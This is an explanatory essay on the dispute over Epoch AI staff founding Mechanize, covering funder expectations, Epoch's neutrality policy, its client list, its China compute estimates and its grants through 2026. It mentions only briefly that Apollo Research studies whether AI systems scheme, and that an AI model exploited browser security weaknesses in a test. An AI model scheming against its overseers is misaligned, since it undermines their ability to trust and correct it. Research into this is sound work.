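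Leong later proposed a compromise in which groups would hire people with varied beliefs but have them accept limits on what they do afterwards, such as not founding a company that undermines the group's mission. A critic replied that a weak norm would not have stopped Mechanize, while a strong one would drive away independent thinkers. A narrower rule might work better, under which forecasting groups keep unpublished findings confidential and staff declare any plans for a related business and step back from overlapping work. Such a rule would have been useful at Epoch, which shared some unpublished work privately and where two of Mechanize's founders planned to stay on after announcing the company. These facts don't show that either founder misused anything.

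### Money given for safety

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Dickens explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the accusation was that Epoch's staff had taken money from people who wanted to slow AI down, then used the results to speed it up. Leong thought this misdescribed the funders, since Open Philanthropy, the largest, more likely wanted to understand AI trends without accidentally speeding up AI. Dickens agreed and corrected the comment.

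Barnett denied ever redirecting money meant for slowing AI, and said that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding. Nobody offered evidence to the contrary. Barnett also thought it absurd that staff would owe lasting loyalty to the views of a former employer's donors. One commenter replied that a time-limited duty not to work for the other side is quite normal, but doubted that Barnett had broken one.

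One commenter made a more careful version of the complaint, directed at Epoch, pointing out that in early 2023 it had been raising money to last until September 2025. The commenter argued that if its leaders' views had changed since, Epoch might have been spending donations that people had made on a different understanding, and perhaps should have offered to return what was left. The commenter conceded that donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for.

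The grants helped Mechanize indirectly by paying for work that gave its founders skills and a reputation. Neel Nanda, who had defended Epoch against Claybrough earlier that year, acknowledged those benefits but saw no betrayal. It seemed to him a fair trade between people whose values only partly overlapped, in which funders got research and researchers got experience they could use anywhere. Funders who dislike that outcome can ask applicants about their plans, but they can't expect grantees to keep using their expertise for the same work.

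### Epoch's choice of projects

A commenter on Leong's post thought that the lesson had little to do with hiring, and that Epoch should instead have avoided projects likely to do more harm than good. The commenter's example was computer-use evaluations, which test whether an agent can operate a computer as an office worker would. The commenter suspected that Besiroglu had used a leadership position to push for such projects, but admitted not knowing whether this was true.

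In December 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo warned that people worried about AI automating AI research were publishing evaluations and raising awareness in AI companies, much as they would if they wanted to speed up that automation. After Mechanize launched, he added that evaluations focus companies' attention, and that researchers at those companies had described evaluations as a bottleneck. This criticism would apply even if nobody had left Epoch to found Mechanize.

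Computer-use evaluations are especially easy to turn into training material. A test that asks an agent to complete a form in a simulated office already includes a starting situation, tools and a grader, so a developer could train on it with few changes. But the commenter did not name an Epoch evaluation or a developer that had gained from one. Paul Christiano's argument for publishing tests of AI agents also counts in Epoch's favour, because such tests show the public what agents can do. Of the four charges, this one concerns Epoch's own conduct most directly, but proving it would require evidence of how developers used the evaluations.

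### The founders' case for faster AI

Barnett argued that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, and would not predictably cause long-term harm large enough to outweigh those benefits. He also thought a "software singularity" was unlikely, meaning a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research so quickly that many years of progress happen in months, even without more chips.

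thezvi thought much of the disagreement came down to timing. The founders did not expect superintelligence before about 2045, and if they were right, automating ordinary tasks sooner could make sense. If it was close, their work would leave less time to prepare. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the goal itself, because automating the whole economy could gradually deprive humans of power even if no AI ever rebelled.

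Some people concerned about risk were more sympathetic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed a push towards specialised AI as an alternative to superintelligence. Ngo answered that Mechanize had announced one of the least specialised products imaginable, since it wanted agents that could handle long, vague tasks and deal with setbacks. One of the company's investors said that economically useful AI was less worrying than the "geniuses in a data center" that leading AI companies seemed to want. That defence weakened when Mechanize turned to software engineering, which AI companies need to build better AI.

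Erdil now takes rapid self-improvement seriously, though he still doesn't expect it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), he gave a software singularity a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he thinks it is too early to pause AI development, but he agreed that society needs a plan. Some of his shorter-term expectations have changed a lot. In April 2025, he and Besiroglu said AI was "very far" from picking up a newly released video game and playing it. He now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, in 2027.

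Even at 10 percent, a company that automates software engineering runs a real risk of hastening the outcome its critics fear, though how much is unclear. One forum commenter found the alarm strange because founders often start hugely ambitious AI companies, and most fail. Google's interest makes it hard to call Mechanize a failure, but the price shows only what its skills were worth to one company trying to catch up in coding. Google might otherwise have hired similar engineers elsewhere. Even thezvi, who disagreed strongly with the founders, no longer worried about such ventures drawing more money into AI, only about which abilities they advanced.

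### Sevilla's views and Epoch's

Sevilla wrote on X that week that he saw a 15 percent chance of AI turning out net bad for humans and expected almost full automation of society by about 2045. He opposed export controls and again favoured faster development, adding that getting explosive growth in 10 years rather than 20 might make a big difference for some of his older relatives.

Sevilla also considered an extreme trade, though he did not think the world faced such a choice. He would not wait 100 years to cut the risk from 15 percent to 1 percent, because almost everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. But he would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk by a factor of 100, to 0.15 percent. The two reduced risks differ by less than one percentage point, so his answers are better read as a sign of how much he dislikes delay than as an exact measure of the risk he would accept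 to avoid it.

Some readers objected that, like politicians, people whose work affects everyone should not favour their own families. A defender replied that Epoch could hardly help Sevilla's relatives without helping everyone else alive, so Sevilla was favouring present people over future ones. One of the objectors answered that interests differ even among the living, since people over about 50 have more reason to gamble on fast progress than young children do.

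Habryka and Nanda disagreed about what Sevilla's statements showed about his motives. Nanda thought reducing existential risk was one of Sevilla's sincere motives, and that Sevilla differed from his critics mainly about which dangers were likely and what would help. Habryka thought existential risk was not among Sevilla's main reasons for working at Epoch, since Sevilla had said he would not endanger his family and the current generation for a small reduction in long-term risk. Nanda answered that someone can care about two things and still refuse to give up a lot of one for a little of the other.

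Nanda was right that the refusal doesn't show indifference, and the concentration of power that Sevilla still feared could be an existential danger. But Habryka's narrower claim about Sevilla's main reasons fits that week's statements at least as well. Another commenter suggested that Sevilla and Epoch thought it was good for people to be better informed about AI, without having a detailed theory of how this would reduce risk.

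As in his reply to Claybrough, Sevilla said he was not speaking for Epoch. He wanted its work to be useful to people whatever they believed, and pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid progress, relied heavily on Epoch's work even though he disagreed with them. But a director's views can affect what a group publishes, especially if the group weighs possible harms case by case. A director who would accept a little more risk for earlier benefits has less reason to hold back a finding that might speed up AI.

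## Epoch's declared neutrality, its clients and its funders, June 2025 to December 2026

Sevilla set out Epoch AI's official position in *What is Epoch?* on 5 June 2025. The organisation would take no side on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and would choose its projects by whether they help people understand where AI is going.

### The argument for neutrality

Sevilla began by arguing that, by default, a few people who work closely with AI hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and outside researchers learn less and learn it later. He said that publishing data narrows this gap and that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average, although he did not expect to agree with every decision that Epoch informed.

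On this view, Epoch can publish without first settling whether faster AI is good. Its staff disagree about that, and as an organisation it is "decidedly neutral". It will continue to do work that advances AI or slows it down, as long as the main purpose is public understanding. Sevilla acknowledged that the FrontierMath benchmark, bottleneck studies and scaling-law research might all help developers.

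AI companies know more than outsiders about their own models, but how much this matters depends on the question. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) asked Denain, the head of Epoch's insights team, what the companies might know about AI speeding up its own development. Denain did not think they were seeing anything specific that should make outsiders far more alarmed, and he thought the public evidence was already enough to take the possibility seriously. But he suggested that companies might get early warning from internal figures, such as how much computing each new training method saves. If he is right, outsiders mainly lack a good idea of when this speed-up might happen.

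The claim about better decisions is harder to assess. Chris Leong replied on LessWrong that one would expect it to be true by default. But three Epoch staff, who must have known far more than the average reader, had just made what Leong called "an incredibly bad decision" by founding Mechanize. Leong added that people had once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment.

An example of three people can't refute a claim about averages, and it will persuade only readers who already think Mechanize was a mistake. Sevilla's post also mentions that Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, left to start Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies, among other things, whether AI systems scheme. Many of Mechanize's critics would welcome that departure. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu both worked on Epoch's early data before founding organisations with very different aims.

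Leong's example shows that information can help people pursue their aims without bringing those aims closer together. An investor who uses Epoch's forecasts to back the right chipmaker has decided well, and so has a regulator who uses them to set a sensible threshold. Whether everyone else is better off depends on the combined effect of the two decisions. In some of the race models that Armstrong and others have studied, the risk of disaster rises even though each team responds sensibly to what it learns.

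Research with a neutral purpose may not have a neutral effect. Suppose Epoch publishes a study of power shortages only to inform the public. If utilities build more plants because of it and no government does anything, the study has sped up AI. The 2025 policy omits the test of weighing harm against benefit that Sevilla described in 2022, though Epoch may still apply it internally. As written, the policy doesn't limit how much a project with an acceptable purpose may speed up AI.

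### Rules for benchmarks, clients and former staff

After the FrontierMath controversy, Epoch promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to tell every contributor who the funders were. It also promised to name the funders when it released a benchmark, and to give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the benchmark or by letting any company use it for a fee.

These rules address secrecy and favouritism but do little to limit acceleration. If a good test helps one company improve its models, selling access to every company may help them all.

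When Epoch considers a client, it asks whether the project will deepen Epoch's understanding, whether it can publish the results and whether it can learn from the client. It prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, especially governments. Epoch now also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients by accident. This keeps donors from paying for an investment firm's research, but the advice still helps the client, who will normally pay only if they expect it to be worth more than the fee. Epoch also prefers influential clients, which is likely to make the effect of its advice larger, whether that speeds AI up or slows it down.

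Sevilla wrote that Epoch is not a company incubator but sees it as natural for staff to move on. He said it is happy to employ people with different beliefs as long as their work fits its mission, and then to part ways. If they want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it may negotiate a deal at a fair price. This partly answers Oliver Habryka's question about whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks. But Sevilla proposed no limits on what people do after they leave, so Epoch did not adopt the kind of norm Leong had wanted.

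### Public data and private advice

Epoch AI publishes a list of its clients, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It gives the type of work but not the fees. These are the main clients among regulators, evaluators, AI developers and investors:

| Client | Work | Years |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models | Technical consultations | 2026 |
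| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations | 2024–25 |
| METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities | Building a software engineering benchmark | 2025 |
| OpenAI | FrontierMath, an audit of its data, and a verifier for a set of open problems | 2024–26 |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report, model evaluations, and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" | 2024–26 |
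| xAI | Model evaluations | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark | 2024 |
| Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs, part of an investment firm | Consultations | 2025–26 |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investor | Research on reinforcement learning scaling trends | 2025 |

Two of these projects are close to Mechanize's business. Mechanize builds environments for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Research on how this training scales could help an investor judge whether to back such companies. A verifier, which checks proposed solutions to problems, could also grade answers in a training environment. Epoch lists the verifier as part of a benchmark project, and there is no sign that OpenAI has trained models with it.

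Some of Epoch's paid work also produces public data. ARIA, a British research funder, commissioned work on compute trends, and Sentinel Bio paid for an analysis of AI models trained on biological sequences. Epoch gave each client a short private report on its strategic questions and published the data it had collected.

Other services are for the client alone. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers answers within 24 hours to clients on a retainer, and these can include market forecasts "to guide business decision-making". It lists the EU AI Office, Sequoia and Bridgewater as current or former clients. Epoch also offers to monitor data centres, including sites not yet in its public database, though its client list doesn't show that anyone has bought this.

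Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions* require Epoch and its clients to keep each other's confidential information private. Epoch's advice does not count as investment advice under its *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services*, which protects Epoch legally. An investment firm presumably still pays for the advice because it helps the firm invest.

Sevilla's argument about the information gap supports publishing data for everyone, but not selling private advice, which gives the client an advantage over everyone else. He defends paid work on other grounds, saying that the income subsidises public research and that clients give useful feedback and point Epoch to urgent questions. This may be a good arrangement, but without knowing the fees, outsiders can't tell how much public research the private work pays for.

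Private advice can also discourage investment. Epoch AI sells one-hour calls with a senior analyst and suggests using them to check claims about a model's training compute. Suppose a start-up tells investors that it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, using 5,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could have done only about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and even at peak speed only 3.9 × 10^25. An investor who learned this might keep the money, or might put it into a more competent company that would do more to speed up AI.

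### What users have done with the work

Sevilla wrote that Epoch had partnered repeatedly with the UK science department to inform its policy decisions. The repeated partnerships show that officials wanted the advice, but neither Sevilla nor Epoch's client list names a decision that the advice changed. This is only weak evidence that it had no effect, because Epoch cannot always publish what it tells governments about sensitive topics.

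Epoch AI supplies data on models, costs and bottlenecks to the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI. It also says its joint report with EPRI, the electricity research institute, helps energy and technology companies plan for AI's effect on power grids. Such planning could lead to earlier construction, but Epoch gives no example of a plant or power line that a company built because of the report.

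Sevilla had already named two forecasts that relied on Epoch's work, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner evidently valued Epoch's measurements, since he gave it $200,000 in January 2025 to pilot a new benchmark, but his forecast might have been the same without them. Such forecasts also spread Epoch's numbers to people who may never have heard of Epoch, which makes its influence hard to trace.

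Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, built much of a lecture in Oxford around the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 40 benchmarks into one score for comparing models. Clark (2026) says in *Import AI 458* that the index's rising line gives him "a sense of vertigo". He used this trend to argue that people should prepare for AI that can design its own successors, which he thought could arrive within two years. He also said that an orderly slowdown would probably be good if possible, but that competition between companies and countries was an obstacle.

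Clark did not need Epoch to know that AI was improving. He had read and summarised AI research for ten years, had co-founded the AI Index, and could see how AI had changed work at Anthropic. With Epoch's index, he could explain the trend clearly to other people, but he did not describe any decision at Anthropic that depended on it.

Analysts also borrow Epoch's methods. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", calculated as Epoch does by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. ChinaTalk argued that the US government needs "Know Your Customer" rules or something similar to learn how China uses American computing power. A common unit makes that argument easier to follow, but the article does not show that officials acted on it.

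### Measuring risk and China's computing capacity

By late 2026, Epoch was publishing some measurements of risk, which its management had earlier chosen not to do. In October, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, announced data on whether AI's growing hacking abilities were affecting people's lives (Stewart, 2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the newsletter that a November test showed a freely available AI model could exploit security weaknesses in a popular web browser.

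This work partly answers Jonathan Claybrough's complaint about Epoch's silence on risk. It fits Epoch's neutrality because Epoch can measure a danger without recommending a policy. Epoch still calls itself a "nonadvocacy" organisation in *For press*.

Epoch has also published a lot about China. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Stewart described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Stewart also described research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

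Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one large Chinese data centre has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, and other evidence. At 40 percent utilisation, the site could carry out about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Epoch expects its capacity to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

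Another 2026 report by Epoch AI compares Huawei's chip production with Nvidia's. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total computing power of its chips is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's lead to shrink to 11-fold in memory but grow to 9-fold in computing power per gigabyte. Huawei's total would then be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would have 11 times as much memory, and its total would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

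American officials could read these figures as a reason to keep export controls on memory and chips. People who want to slow AI down could use them to argue that the United States can wait because China is so far behind. That would remove some of the competitive pressure Clark described, and it fits the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that states compete less when they discover a wide gap. An investor might conclude that Nvidia will have little competition from Huawei. Chinese planners could learn which shortages matter most, but Huawei presumably knows its own supply better than Epoch does.

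### Funding after the Mechanize dispute

In April 2025, Leong predicted that the departures would probably make it harder for Epoch to find funding. A funder worried about existential risk now had less reason to think that Epoch did more good than harm, Leong argued, even though its research was of high quality. These are the grants that Epoch AI has listed since then from two funders concerned about such risks:

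| Date | Funder | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coefficient Giving | General support | $8,500,000 |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Public data centre tracker | $2,740,000 |
| May 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support | $195,000 |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Computing budget | $600,000 |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | General support | $22,732,096 |
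| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support | $451,000 |

The first grant is weak evidence about the prediction. Epoch gives only the month of the grant, and Mechanize's founders announced the company in the middle of that month, so Coefficient Giving may have decided before the dispute began. The October 2026 grant is much better evidence, because it came a year and a half later and was larger than the combined $21.8 million in grants that Epoch lists from the same funder between June 2022 and April 2025.

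The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are smaller but also count against the prediction. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the fund supports projects that reduce global catastrophic risks, so it is the kind of funder Leong had in mind. Epoch lists no grants from it before 2026.

Leong was therefore wrong if the prediction meant that Epoch would end up with less money. Epoch may have had to work harder to raise its money, or other donors may have turned it down. Coefficient Giving, which knew Epoch well and wanted its data, gave about 97 percent of the grant money that Epoch has listed since May 2025, leaving out one grant of undisclosed size. The total mostly reflects that one funder's judgement, so it is weaker evidence of how other donors saw the dispute.

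Epoch AI also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains from these stocks would give it more to spend when its work matters most. If AI grows quickly, Epoch may have to pay more for staff and computing, and the stocks would help cover the cost.

The investments also give Epoch a financial interest in a subject on which it claims to be neutral. In the discussion of Leong's prediction, one commenter worried that optimists about AI can easily find ways to make money that depend on not changing their minds, and that this can distort even honest people's views. The commenter was thinking of the people who left, but the worry also applies to Epoch, which owns AI stocks and sells market forecasts to investors. Epoch doesn't say how much stock it holds, so the size of this incentive is unclear. Its dependence on Coefficient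 Giving, which has long been concerned about the dangers of AI, is probably a stronger incentive.
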